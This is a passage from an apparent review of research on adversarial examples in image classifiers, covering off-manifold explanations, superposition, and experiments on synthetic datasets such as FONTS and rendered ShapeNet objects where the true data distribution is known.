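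Leftover initial weights and overfitting are therefore separate causes of tilt. More data should reduce overfitting, but it would not change the weights in completely flat directions. Tanay and Griffin's hypothesis would be weakened if deep networks proved just as fragile when they do not overfit. They could not test this because they knew of no effective way to regularise deep networks. Even for SVMs, the penalty on weights helped only when it acted directly on pixel values. When a standard preprocessing step first gave every direction equal variance, perturbations of about 10⁻¹⁸ changed the output of an SVM with a test error of 1.5%.

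The manifold's codimension, which is the number of input dimensions minus the manifold's own dimension, also matters. It is the focus of *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018). A robust classifier must be correct at every point within a distance ε of the manifold. These points form a tube with as many dimensions as the input space, even if the manifold is a line, so a classifier can be right everywhere on the manifold and wrong in much of the tube.

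With m unused directions of weight w, the distance in the linear example is 1/√(1 + m·w²). For w = 0.1, it falls from 0.77 with 70 unused directions to 0.12 with 7,000. But the distance stays the same if w shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. High codimension therefore makes a classifier vulnerable only if its weights in the unused directions are large enough. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell also find that some learning methods are less sensitive to codimension than others, and they prove that nearest-neighbour classifiers, which copy the label of the closest training input, are robust if the training data cover the manifold densely enough.

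This explanation depends heavily on fragility increasing with codimension in the networks people use, and the evidence for that is mixed. When Tanay and Griffin enlarged images of digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, fooling a linear SVM on 99% of them still took about the same change per pixel. But they had also added noise to every pixel, so the data varied somewhat in the extra directions. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested deep networks on photographs and found that attacks needed less change per pixel at higher resolution.

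Even when the data manifold is known, the best decision boundary depends on how an attacker may change the input. For Gilmer and colleagues' two spheres, the boundary that best resists changes limited by straight-line distance is 0.15 from each sphere. If the limit instead applies to each coordinate separately, the best boundary comes within about 0.03 of the inner sphere, according to Khoury and Hadfield-Menell's formula. They conclude that in general no single boundary is optimal against both kinds of attack.

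### Boundaries that follow the data

In the linear example, the unused weights are left over from before training. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, argue that training can actively make a network more sensitive off the manifold, because this makes the data easier to separate.

They picture the data as a horizontal sheet inside a three-dimensional box, with red and blue points arranged like the squares of a chessboard. When they trained a small network on such data, the boundary lay almost flat against the sheet rather than forming the vertical walls one might expect. It had shallow dimples that passed below the red points and above the blue ones. The boundary moved close to the sheet during the first few rounds of training, which they call the clinging phase, and formed the dimples later. If the network's confidence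 changes steeply in the vertical direction, the boundary needs to bend only slightly to put each point on the correct side.

A short vertical step is then enough to cross the boundary. The perturbation looks like noise because it is roughly perpendicular to the direction of the other class's images. On this view, adversarial training mainly deepens the dimples.

The model also offers an explanation for an experiment by Ilyas and colleagues. They perturbed images to fool one network, then trained a second network only on the perturbed images, labeled with the first network's wrong answers. The second network still classified many ordinary test images correctly. According to Shamir and colleagues, each perturbation moves an image a short way across the first network's boundary. The second network has to separate the moved images by their wrong labels, and it does so with a boundary close to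 the original one.

The evidence for a clinging phase in large networks is limited. When Shamir and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the decision boundary fell quickly and then levelled off, as their model predicts. But the distance was already small before training, so it had little room to fall. They also leave open why perturbations that fool one network often fool others.

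Off-manifold sensitivity could also explain why some networks have more interpretable gradients. A gradient shows how strongly each pixel affects the output. Viewed as an image, it usually looks like noise for an ordinary network, but for an adversarially trained one it often resembles parts of the object. In the linear example, the gradient is the weight vector, and seven eighths of its squared length lies off the manifold. Reducing the unused weights from 0.1 to 0.01 increases the distance to the boundary from 0.35 to 0.97 and puts 93% of the gradient's squared length along the manifold, where changes correspond to differences between real inputs.

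In *Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023), Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju propose that models have perceptually aligned gradients because they are robust to off-manifold perturbations. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) had earlier conjectured that adversarial training removes the decision boundary's tilt along directions of low variance, and reported that training against stronger attacks brought adversarial examples closer to the image manifold. A network that resisted off-manifold changes but still had noise-like gradients would be evidence against the 2023 explanation. A network that had meaningful gradients but was fragile to off-manifold changes would be weaker evidence, because a gradient describes only very small changes and the network could still be fragile slightly further from the image.

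### The images a network is confident about

A more recent approach measures the network instead of the data. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, a preprint from March 2026, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli study the perceptual manifold, the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a given class. They set the confidence threshold at 0.9 for CIFAR-10 networks.

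To sample from the region, they start with an image whose pixel values are all random. They repeatedly adjust the pixels in the direction that most increases the network's confidence in c, keeping all values between 0 and 1, and stop once the confidence passes the threshold.

They then estimate the dimension of the region in two ways. The first, the participation ratio, is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λ's are the variances of the samples along their main directions of variation. It would be 50 if the samples varied equally in 50 directions and not at all in the others. The second compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, which become more alike as the dimension grows. Their median ratio is 1.035 in 20 dimensions and 1.0014 in 500. This method underestimates high dimensions when samples are limited, so its results for the confident regions are lower bounds.

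| Network | Pixel values | Participation ratio, natural images | Participation ratio, confident region | Neighbour estimate, natural images | Neighbour estimate, confident region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 | about 20 | at least 500 |
| CLIP, small images of cats | 3,072 | 10 | 2,650 | 21 | at least 412 |
| CLIP, full-size room photographs | 150,528 | about 20 | over 135,000 | about 45 | at least 3,450 |
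| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 | – | – |

CLIP compares images with text, so the region for a phrase contains all images whose similarity to that phrase is at least 0.6. Ordinary photographs that match a phrase score only about 0.3. The region for a string of random letters had about the same dimension as the region for "a photo of a bedroom", and samples from both looked like noise.

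Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently accept exponentially many images that people would not. They argue that the region of accepted images is so large that it comes close to every image, including correctly classified ones. They illustrate this with a randomly placed ellipsoid in a 3,072-dimensional cube. Each direction in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds an average of 1/6 to the squared distance from a random point. The squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one that extends in every direction.

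They compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks by robust accuracy, the share of test images a network still classifies correctly when an attacker can change each pixel by up to 8/255. More robust networks had lower-dimensional confident regions. Their participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for a network with 0% robust accuracy to about 250 for the most robust networks, which is still about 25 times the value for natural images. In one network with 71% robust accuracy, the samples for horse, dog and deer were recognisable, and those regions had participation ratios between 80 and 140. In a network with 43% robust accuracy, the ratios ranged from 1,397 to 3,016 and none of the samples were recognisable.

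The correlation is clear, but the dimension estimates depend partly on the sampling method. A million images of uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, almost the same as the least robust network's region. If the search reaches high confidence after changing the noise only slightly, the samples keep nearly all of the noise's variation. Robust networks require larger changes, which replace more of that variation. The measured dimension may therefore partly reflect how far the search has to move, which is closely related to robustness.

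The comparison with people is also uneven, because the figures of 10 to 20 describe natural photographs, a much narrower set than all the images people would call cats. That larger set extends in every pixel direction too, since a person still sees a cat after someone adds faint noise to a photograph of one.

High dimension alone does not make a classifier fragile either. If the weights on the 700 unused coordinates in the linear example were zero, those coordinates would not affect the classifier's confidence. Its confident region would extend in every direction, yet no off-manifold perturbation could fool it. Salvatore and colleagues' stronger claim, that robustness requires low-dimensional regions, therefore cannot hold for every classifier, although it may hold for image networks.

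Some researchers regard off-manifold explanations as incomplete because Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on the manifold. A large region of inputs that the model confidently assigns to one class could account for both on-manifold and off-manifold examples.

### Interference between features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) look for the cause of adversarial examples in how a network stores information. They assume that each feature the network detects, such as an edge or a texture, corresponds to a direction in its activation space. A layer with n units can have at most n mutually perpendicular directions. Superposition means storing more than n features by using directions that overlap slightly.

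Because of the overlap, activating one feature slightly activates others. This causes little trouble on ordinary inputs, because few features are active at once and the network can learn to suppress weak signals. But an attacker can activate many overlapping features by a small amount each, so that their combined effect on a chosen feature is large. The arithmetic is the same as in the linear example, with other features in place of the 700 unused directions.

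Gorton and Lewis tested this with small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features rarer led the networks to use more superposition, and their vulnerability to attack generally increased, although it fell temporarily when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition, so superposition and vulnerability affected each other in these networks.

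The evidence from larger networks is indirect. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which are meant to break activations into separate features, on several versions of ResNet-18. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which suggests that those versions have less superposition. A strong attack also increased the average number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351. Nobody can yet adjust superposition directly in a network of this size, so it isn't known how much of the network's fragility superposition causes. If a network stayed just as fragile after losing its superposition, that would be strong evidence against superposition as the main cause.

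This explanation depends on the difference between ordinary combinations of features and the worst possible ones, not on whether an input is on or off the manifold. Suppose that each of the 100 features is active independently in 10% of inputs. Every combination is then possible, so an attack that activates 50 of them need not leave the support of the data. But fewer than one input in 10²³ would have 50 or more active features. The interference would be the same whether or not such an input also lay off a manifold. Superposition could also be one reason why a network has the unwanted sensitivity that the geometric explanations describe.

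### Measuring an unknown manifold

The main objection to off-manifold explanations is that nobody knows the manifold of natural images, so claims that a perturbation leaves it often rest on assumption. For example, Liu, Guo and Gao (2026), in *Anchoring Adversarial Trajectories to Data Manifolds*, assume that standard attacks mostly move perpendicular to the manifold. To keep their own attack closer to it, they use approximations such as resizing the image and reducing its colour depth.

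There is no known way to find the exact manifold, so Shamir and colleagues approximated it with autoencoders, which compress an image into a short latent code and reconstruct it from that code. They changed each number in the code slightly to find the directions in which the reconstruction could vary, then measured how much of an adversarial perturbation lay along those directions. In the table, a higher ratio of total length to on-manifold length means that more of the perturbation is off the manifold.

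| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 784 | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| Dimensions of the approximate manifold | 16 | 128 | 3,584 |
| Total length ÷ on-manifold length, random direction | 7.0 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Total length ÷ on-manifold length, adversarial perturbation | 3.7 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Distance needed on the manifold ÷ distance without restriction | 3.6 | 6.2 | 5.7 |

Most of each perturbation was off the approximate manifold, but the same is true of a random direction, because the manifold has so few dimensions. CIFAR-10 was the only dataset where the adversarial perturbation pointed further away from the manifold's directions than a random direction does. On MNIST, the share of its length along the manifold was almost twice that of a random direction. These results support the claim that perturbations are mostly off-manifold, but give little support to the idea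 that networks become especially sensitive in off-manifold directions.

The last row adds less evidence than it seems to. If a classifier is roughly linear near an image, restricting an attack to the manifold increases the required distance by the ratio in the row above, and the two rows nearly match.

The approximation may also be too coarse. The CIFAR-10 reconstructions were on average 7.88 away from the original images, about 26 times the length of a typical perturbation. Shamir and colleagues also report a mean squared error that would imply a distance of about 0.55, which is still longer than a typical perturbation. So they measured the manifold's directions at a point further from the image than the adversarial example was.

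One reply to the objection is that the on-manifold parts of the perturbations made visual sense. In one case, the change began to open the loops of an "8" to turn it into a "2", which suggests that the autoencoder had captured some real directions of variation. Another reply is that the argument doesn't have to assume an exact manifold. Tanay and Griffin measured how much their digits varied in each direction, and their argument requires only that some directions have low variance. It could therefore still apply if Guth and colleagues are right that textured photographs vary in nearly every dimension. Researchers can also generate images by a known process, as Stutz and colleagues did, and measure the distance to the manifold directly.

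## Experiments on images whose true distribution is known

When researchers generate every image from a few known numbers, they can calculate where an adversarial example lies relative to the data manifold. Stutz and colleagues did this with pictures of letters and found that ordinary adversarial perturbations leave the manifold almost at right angles. They also found errors on the manifold, but these became harder to find with more training images, while ordinary attacks kept succeeding about as often. Madan and colleagues later rendered three-dimensional objects with known camera and lighting settings, and found errors close to most of the images they tested.

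### The FONTS dataset

FONTS contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts from Google's public collection. Stutz and colleagues made 112 images of each letter in each font. For each image, they drew two numbers for shift, two for shear, one for scale and one for rotation, each uniformly at random from a fixed range. The scale factor ranges from 0.75 to 1.15 and the rotation from -90 to 90 degrees.

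The manifold therefore consists of 10,000 separate surfaces, one for each combination of letter and font. Each surface is six-dimensional and lies in a 784-dimensional pixel space. All settings of the six numbers are equally likely, so an error anywhere on these surfaces is an in-distribution adversarial example, not just an on-manifold one, provided the letter keeps its label.

That condition can fail even here. An "H" turned by 90 degrees looks like an "I" with serifs, and both letters are in the dataset. Stutz and colleagues label every image made from an "H" as an "H". Under their Definition 1, the right label would be whichever letter more often produces such an image. Researchers could in principle calculate that label, because they know the process that made the images.

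The classifiers were small networks with three convolutional layers. To vary how well they generalised, Stutz and colleagues trained them on 250 to 40,000 images, with five networks for each training-set size, and averaged the results.

### Measuring how far an attack leaves the manifold

Stutz and colleagues first ran a standard attack on 1,000 test images. It changes each pixel by up to 0.3, follows the gradient of the classifier's loss for up to 40 steps, and stops as soon as the predicted label changes. For each adversarial image x̃, they then looked for the closest image on the manifold, called the projection of x̃:

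π(x̃) = dec(z̃), where z̃ is the z that minimises ‖dec(z) − x̃‖.

Here dec is the function that draws the letter from the six numbers z. The search keeps the letter and font of the original image and adjusts z by gradient descent.

If an attack turned a letter by five degrees and added noise, the projection would be the turned letter, and the remaining distance would measure the noise alone. In the experiment, the projection was almost always the original test image. The attacks had therefore not noticeably shifted, turned or stretched the letters, and the distance to the manifold was practically the full length of the perturbation.

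This is direct evidence that ordinary adversarial examples lie off the manifold, because it does not depend on a learned approximation. But, as with Shamir and colleagues' measurements on learned manifolds, random directions give almost the same result. In 784 dimensions, a random direction has on average only 6/784 of its squared length along a six-dimensional surface, so it leaves the surface at about 85 degrees. A random perturbation would therefore end up at a distance from the surface of more than 99% of the perturbation's length.

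Stutz and colleagues repeated the test on EMNIST, a large collection of handwritten characters whose manifold is unknown. They approximated the manifold near each adversarial example by the flat surface through the original image and the 50 training images nearest to the adversarial example. The distance from ordinary adversarial examples to this surface was again about equal to the length of the perturbation. A random perturbation would also end about 97% of its length away from the surface, so the comparison with errors found by searching along a learned manifold is more informative. Those errors lay clearly closer to the surface than ordinary adversarial examples did.

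In EMNIST, some background pixels have the same value in every image, so a perturbation that changes one of them produces an image with zero probability under the data distribution.

Neither measurement can be used to detect attacks on a deployed classifier, which receives only the altered image. The FONTS search uses the original image's letter and font, and the EMNIST calculation starts from the original image itself.

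Stutz and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason for the right angle. If training has made the loss equally low at every point of the manifold near x, the gradient of the loss has no component along the manifold, so an attack that follows the gradient must start by moving straight off it. The argument's weak point is its assumption of constant loss, which cannot hold all the way to an on-manifold error because the loss has to rise before the classifier's answer changes.

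### Searching for errors along the manifold

To find errors on the manifold, Stutz and colleagues applied the same kind of attack to the latent code instead of the pixels. They looked for a small change ζ to the code z of an image with label y that makes the classifier's loss as large as possible:

maximise L(f(dec(z + ζ)), y), with no entry of ζ larger than 0.3 in size.

Every image that this search visits lies on the manifold, because dec produces only images on the manifold. Changing the pixels first and then moving the result back to the manifold would be less direct, since the move back could undo most of the change.

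On FONTS, the misclassified images were letters in a slightly different position, size or slant. For EMNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CelebA (photographs of celebrities' faces), Stutz and colleagues trained generative models called VAE-GANs to serve as dec. A VAE-GAN is an autoencoder trained alongside a second network that classifies images as real or generated. On these datasets, the attack made changes such as removing the tail of an "8" or the collar of a pullover.

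These errors were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples and usually required a larger change in pixel space. An unrestricted attack almost always ends off the manifold because errors there are closer to the original image.

### Test error and robustness

Training on more images lowered both the classifiers' test error and the success rate of the latent-code attack on correctly classified images. The two were most clearly related on FONTS and EMNIST. The success rate of the ordinary attack barely changed with test error, except in adversarially trained networks. Stutz and colleagues conclude that on-manifold robustness is essentially generalisation, while robustness to ordinary attacks is mostly independent of generalisation.

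For the two spheres of Gilmer and colleagues, by contrast, the error rate largely determined the distance to the nearest error. But their attack stayed on the spheres, so it resembles the latent-code attack rather than the ordinary one.

Lower test error does not necessarily make a classifier more robust to on-manifold attacks, because test error measures the total probability of the errors, not how many correctly classified inputs are close to one. In the earlier example in the plane, the rule with its threshold at 1.05 misclassifies 2.5% of inputs. An attacker who can move a point by 0.1 along the line succeeds for the inputs between 1.05 and 1.15, which are about 5% of those classified correctly. Moving the threshold to 1.025 halves the error rate, but the attacker still succeeds for about 5%, because about as many correctly classified inputs lie within 0.1 of an error as before.

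On FONTS, the two quantities fell together. One possible reason is that the surfaces have only six dimensions, so a small error set can be far from most images. On a sphere in six dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the surface starts about 83% of the way from the centre to the pole, compared with 10% in 500 dimensions. A manifold with hundreds of dimensions might behave more like the two spheres, where even a tiny error set was close to most points.

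The success rate also depends heavily on the choice of attack. In *Supplementary Material for Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele plot success rates for two further latent-code attacks on EMNIST networks with test errors of a few percent. One attack limits the total length of the change to the code, and it succeeded on about 3% of images or fewer. The other, designed by Carlini and Wagner, penalises long changes without setting a fixed limit, and it succeeded on roughly 50 to 60%. Success still rose with test error for both attacks. But a network that misclassifies a few percent of test images can have an error on the learned manifold within reach of about half of the test images, if the attacker may move far enough. Each of these may be an ordinary generalisation error, but the test error alone does not show how many images have one within reach.

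The evidence that ordinary robustness is independent of test error has a different weakness. In an experiment with fully connected networks, the ordinary attack succeeded on nearly 100% of images regardless of test error. A success rate this close to its maximum could hide a moderate improvement in robustness. Two other results partly address this concern. On CelebA, measuring the average size of the perturbation instead of the success rate led to the same conclusion. Attacks designed on one network and applied to another succeeded far less often, on some datasets on 10% of images or fewer. On FONTS and EMNIST, the success of these transferred attacks was still unrelated to test error.

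The result also concerns a single network design as its training set grows. Su and colleagues had compared different designs on ImageNet and found that more accurate networks tended to be less robust. Stutz and colleagues accept that a more accurate design or training method can be less robust, but they claim that giving the same network more data makes it more accurate without making it easier to fool.

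### Training on errors from the manifold

If on-manifold adversarial examples are generalisation errors, training on them should improve accuracy. Stutz and colleagues tested this with on-manifold adversarial training. At each step, they searched for the change to an image's code that most increased the loss, generated the corresponding image, and trained the network to give it the original label.

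On FONTS, this improved accuracy considerably, especially with few training images. Part of the gain could come from training on letters in new positions, since 250 training images contain very few. To test this, Stutz and colleagues trained other networks on letters with random shifts, shears, scales and rotations. These random changes improved accuracy less than changes chosen to fool the network.

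Ordinary adversarial training, in which half of the training images had pixel perturbations, made the networks more robust to ordinary attacks but less accurate on FONTS. A 13-layer ResNet trained this way needed about 1.5 to 2 times as many images to match the accuracy of normal training. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the network having to learn noise patterns that never occur in real images, in addition to the letters. If so, the lower accuracy reflects a need for more data and does not mean that accuracy and robustness are incompatible.

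Each method improved only what it trained for. On-manifold adversarial training left the success of ordinary attacks unchanged. Combining the two methods gave results in between, with better accuracy but less robustness than ordinary adversarial training alone.

### Weaker results on approximate manifolds

The results became less clear as the manifold became harder to approximate. A generator trained on FONTS preserved most of the benefit of on-manifold training. The benefit was smaller but still substantial on EMNIST, and it largely disappeared on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA.

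On Fashion-MNIST, the link between test error and the success of on-manifold attacks was also weaker, which Stutz and colleagues attribute to generated errors that did not resemble the network's real errors closely enough. On CelebA, where the networks classified 56 × 48 pixel pictures as showing men or women, most of the generated errors did not look realistic, but the latent-code attack still succeeded less often as test error fell. This could mean that the link is strong enough to appear even with a poor generator, or that more accurate networks are also better at classifying strange-looking faces.

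The method worked again on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST when Stutz and colleagues dropped the generator and searched over small shifts, shears, scalings and rotations of real images. For these datasets, knowing a few changes that preserve the label helped more than a learned model of the whole manifold.

Having a separate generator for each class also mattered. When Stutz and colleagues used a single generator for all classes, some changes turned one character into another. They reduced the limit on the code from 0.3 to 0.1, but characters still changed class, and training on the altered images gave slightly lower accuracy than normal training.

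*Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Yang and colleagues, 2022) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about on-manifold errors. It reports that attacks along approximate manifolds succeed more often than off-manifold attacks, on both normally and adversarially trained networks. The table gives the networks' accuracy against two attacks that each take many small steps, one on the pixels and one on a generator's latent code.

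| Data | Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent-code attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | normal | 98.8% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
| MNIST | on pixel attacks | 98.7% | 95.5% | 15.5% |
| MNIST | on latent-code attacks | 98.6% | 2.1% | 96.8% |
| MNIST | on both | 98.5% | 95.7% | 96.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | normal | 91.8% | 5.4% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | on pixel attacks | 80.7% | 50.2% | 8.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | on latent-code attacks | 78.9% | 3.2% | 26.7% |
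| CIFAR-10 | on both | 79.2% | 49.8% | 28.5% |
| ImageNet | normal | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| ImageNet | on pixel attacks | 73.3% | 38.9% | 7.2% |
| ImageNet | on latent-code attacks | 78.1% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| ImageNet | on both | 78.0% | 37.9% | 20.5% |

For normally trained networks, only CIFAR-10 supports the claim. On MNIST, the pixel attack was stronger, and on ImageNet, both attacks succeeded almost every time. For networks trained on pixel attacks, the latent-code attack was far stronger on all three datasets, but that training specifically defends against the pixel attack.

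The limits on the two attacks are also not directly comparable. On MNIST, the pixel attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3, while the latent-code attack could change the code by up to 1. Xiao and colleagues chose the limits on the code by how good the generated images looked, and acknowledge that these images can be far from the originals. A looser limit on the code would make the latent-code attack look stronger, so we can't tell from the table which kind of error is closer or more common.

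As Stutz and colleagues also found, training against either attack gives little protection against the other. The results on accuracy agree less well with theirs. Training on latent-code attacks raised accuracy by more than three percentage points on ImageNet but lowered it by almost 13 on CIFAR-10. Stutz and colleagues had found that the benefit depends on how well the generator matches real images, so a poor match may explain the loss on CIFAR-10.

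For a fairer comparison, Xiao and colleagues limited both attacks to the same distance in pixel space. They calculated the directions in which the images of each class vary, ranked them by how much the images vary along them, and restricted each attack to one end of the list. On CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 such directions, a normally trained network kept 12% accuracy when the attack used the 500 directions of greatest variation and 22% when it used the 500 of least variation. Accuracy fell to about 5% when the attack could use all directions.

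This counts against a simple version of the tilting explanation, in which a network is most fragile along the directions in which the data vary least. However, 500 directions approximate a manifold only very loosely. A straight step along a direction in which photographs vary a lot need not lead to another photograph, just as the average of two photographs need not be a photograph.

The paper's figures for adversarially trained networks are harder to use. Xiao and colleagues conclude that these networks are weaker against changes in the directions of greatest variation. But for 1,000 directions, they report in the text an accuracy of 58.74% for the directions of least variation and 66.43% for those of greatest variation. This would imply the opposite, so one of the two statements must be a mistake.

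Xiao and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why ordinary adversarial training might neglect the manifold. They model each class as a Gaussian distribution and fit its variances while an attacker perturbs the data. A number L sets the penalty on large perturbations. In a simplified version of the problem, ordinary adversarial training multiplies the fitted variance λ in each direction by

1/2 + 1/(Lλ) + √(1/4 + 1/(Lλ)).

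With L = 10, a direction with variance 1 grows by a factor of 1.19, while one with variance 0.01 grows by a factor of 13.7. Training therefore adapts mainly to perturbations in directions where the data hardly vary. If the data lie exactly on a flat surface and the attacker changes the latent code instead, every direction along the surface grows by the same factor, again 1.19 for L = 10.

The loss in this model is the negative log-likelihood of the input, which rises whenever a perturbation makes the input less probable, even if the classification doesn't change. The theorem therefore describes which directions training concentrates on under that loss, not how often an attack fools the classifier. Measurements on MNIST and CIFAR-10 were at least consistent with the theorem. When Xiao and colleagues attacked adversarially trained networks, the perturbed images had more variance than the originals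 in the directions of least variation, but not in those of greatest variation.

Other researchers have used on-manifold examples in training for different purposes. In 2020, Lin and colleagues proposed using them to defend against attacks with or without a limit on pixel changes. In 2021, Patel and colleagues used them to make a network's confidence match its accuracy more closely, and Kwon and Lee used them to make compressed networks more robust.

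### Rendered objects with known cameras and lights

To test whether in-distribution errors also occur in images more complex than flat, simple letters, Madan and colleagues rendered about 500,000 images of objects from ShapeNet, a public collection of 3D models. Their rendering program calculates how light falls on an object and what a virtual camera would record. They made 1,000 images of each object, choosing the camera and light settings at random from fixed ranges.

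Ten numbers describe the camera: three for its position, three for the point it looks at, three for which way is up and one for its field of view. Its distance from the object is uniformly distributed between 0.5 and 8 units, and its direction is also uniformly random. Each scene has one to four lights, with random positions, sizes and colours. All objects have the same surface material, so a network cannot recognise a category by its texture.

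Even with these simple rules, the density depends on whether it is measured per unit of distance or per unit of volume. The camera's distance from the object is uniformly distributed, but there is much more space far from the object than near it, so a small region at distance 0.5 is 256 times as likely to contain the camera as a region of equal volume at distance 8. This matters little here, because a small change to the camera barely changes the density.

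Madan and colleagues trained seven networks on these images. A ResNet-18 correctly classified 75% of new images of objects from the training set and 70% of images of new objects. The best network, a convolutional design that is less sensitive to small shifts of the image, reached 82% and 74%. The three transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, scored between 58% and 65%.

Their search method, CMA-Search, starts from the camera settings of a correctly classified image and works as follows:

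1. Draw several new settings from a normal distribution centred on the current ones.
2. Render an image for each setting and run the classifier on it.
3. If the classifier gets any image wrong, stop and return that setting.
4. Otherwise, rank the settings by the classifier's confidence in the correct class, and shift and reshape the distribution towards those with the lowest confidence.
5. Repeat for at most 15 rounds.

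The method needs no gradients. Madan and colleagues had tried gradient descent, which their renderer supports, but they had difficulty finding errors with so few numbers to adjust. The gradient-free method also works for lights.

The search found a nearby error for 71% of correctly classified images when it changed the camera, whose position changed by 1.83% on average. When it changed the lights, it found one for 42%, with an average change of 6.52%. Rendering is slow, so each rate comes from 20 starting images, repeated ten times. If the repeats are independent, the 200 searches give a rate of 71% to within about six percentage points.

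The published steps do not include a check that the new settings stay within the training range. With changes this small, few images should fall outside it unless the search starts near an edge.

An earlier version of the paper gives the same 71% for the ResNet but describes the changes differently, as less than 3.6% in the camera's position and less than 11.6% in the point it looks at. For lighting, it reports errors near 33% of images instead of 42%, and it reports that camera changes fooled the transformers in about 85% of cases. Simple shifts of the flat image had much less effect. Networks designed to ignore such shifts resisted them in almost 95% of cases, but small camera changes still often fooled these networks.

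The earlier version also interpreted the errors differently, as a failure to cope with changes of viewpoint and lighting, and recommended new network designs that would be insensitive to these changes. The current version makes the much larger claim that the errors support a general theory of adversarial examples.

### Whether the errors lie near true class boundaries

According to that theory, most points in a high-dimensional dataset are close to the boundary where the correct label changes. A network can never place this boundary perfectly, and even a slight mistake leaves errors near most inputs. Madan and colleagues contrast this with the possibility that the network has learned an unnecessarily jagged function, with small pockets of error scattered everywhere. Better regularisation, which means penalising jagged functions more strongly during training, would remove these pockets but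 would not correct a misplaced boundary.

They tested the two possibilities on a simpler dataset, with two classes spread evenly over separate regions in 20, 100 or 500 dimensions. The networks classified more than 99% of new points correctly, but CMA-Search still found an error near almost every point unless the training set was very large. Robustness required almost 100 times as many training points in 100 dimensions as in 20, and in 500 dimensions even 10 million points were not enough.

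To see where the errors were, Madan and colleagues took flat slices through the space, each containing a correctly classified point and the error found by searching from it. In every slice they examined, the errors formed one continuous region next to the edge of the class, as the boundary theory predicts. But the slices are biased because each passes through an error that the search reached first, so they could miss isolated pockets of errors elsewhere.

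Another of their experiments fits the theory less well. They took one network that had become robust in 20 dimensions and repeated its training, changing one source of randomness at a time. The search succeeded on 8% of points with new training data from the same distribution, 22% with the same data but random variation in the training process, and 99% with the same data but new initial weights.

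The true boundary and the data's distance from it were the same in all these cases. Closeness to the true boundary may be necessary for such errors, but it cannot explain why one network has them near almost every point and another does not. The initial weights evidently influenced which function the network learned. Since the experiment started from a single robust network, it is uncertain how large this effect is in general.

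Madan and colleagues also added 20,000 of the errors they found to a training set of 100,000 points in 100 dimensions. Their search still found errors every time. They explain that in-distribution errors are just more training data, and 20% more data makes little difference when robustness requires many times as much. Training on errors did help on FONTS, but Stutz and colleagues searched for new errors at every training step and had only six dimensions to cover.

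The boundary theory has much less support for the rendered objects. Madan and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot make the same slices for these images. A more fundamental problem is that changing the camera settings does not change an object's correct label, so the space of those settings contains no true class boundary. A search that moves only the camera can show that the network's own boundary is close, but not that the true one is.

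The theory could still hold in pixel space, where a car seen from one angle might closely resemble some other object. To test this, researchers would have to measure the distance between images of different classes or ask people which images they find ambiguous. The boundary theory would gain support if people also hesitated over the images that the search returned, but if people found them easy, the network's errors would be far from any true boundary.

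In the earlier version, Madan and colleagues plotted the camera settings of misclassified images and found them spread over the whole range, with no clear pattern separating them from those of correctly classified images. In the space of camera settings, the errors look more like scattered pockets than the result of a single misplaced boundary.

The networks' modest accuracy also makes the results less surprising. The ResNet misclassified a quarter of randomly chosen views. If its errors were scattered evenly among the views, five random views would include at least one error 76% of the time. The small size of the changes is therefore more notable than the existence of errors. A comparison with random camera changes of the same size would show how much the search contributes. If random changes caused errors almost as often as the search did, an ordinary user who moved a camera slightly would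 meet these errors regularly, but if they almost never did, the errors would matter mainly to someone who looked for them.

### What a known distribution provides, and its cost

When researchers know the process that generates the images, they can check that an image lies in the distribution and know which object it shows, instead of assuming both. They can also draw as many new images as they need. They can therefore measure how often a classifier fails. The ResNet fails on about 25% of random views.

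That rate applies only to the artificial distribution. Half of the camera positions in Madan and colleagues' images look up at the object from below, and the camera may be tilted at any angle. People rarely photograph a car that way. In FONTS, a letter lying on its side is as common as an upright one. A network would do better on real photographs than its 25% rate implies if it fails mostly on unusual views, and worse if it fails mostly on common ones.

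Knowing the density allows a partial correction. If someone measured how often real cameras take each view, they could weight each rendered image by its real frequency divided by its frequency in the dataset, then recalculate the failure rate. The rendered objects would still have a single surface material and would still not look like photographs.

Madan and colleagues tried to apply their method to real images, using a learned model that predicts from one photograph how the scene would look from a slightly different position. Starting from ImageNet photographs, CMA-Search found small camera movements that made both a ResNet-18 and CLIP misclassify the image. The researchers discarded the blurry pictures that the view-prediction model sometimes produced. The pictures look far more natural than the rendered objects, but the researchers concede in the earlier version of the paper that nobody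 can be entirely sure they are in-distribution.

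## Testing inputs by their likelihood under a learned generative model

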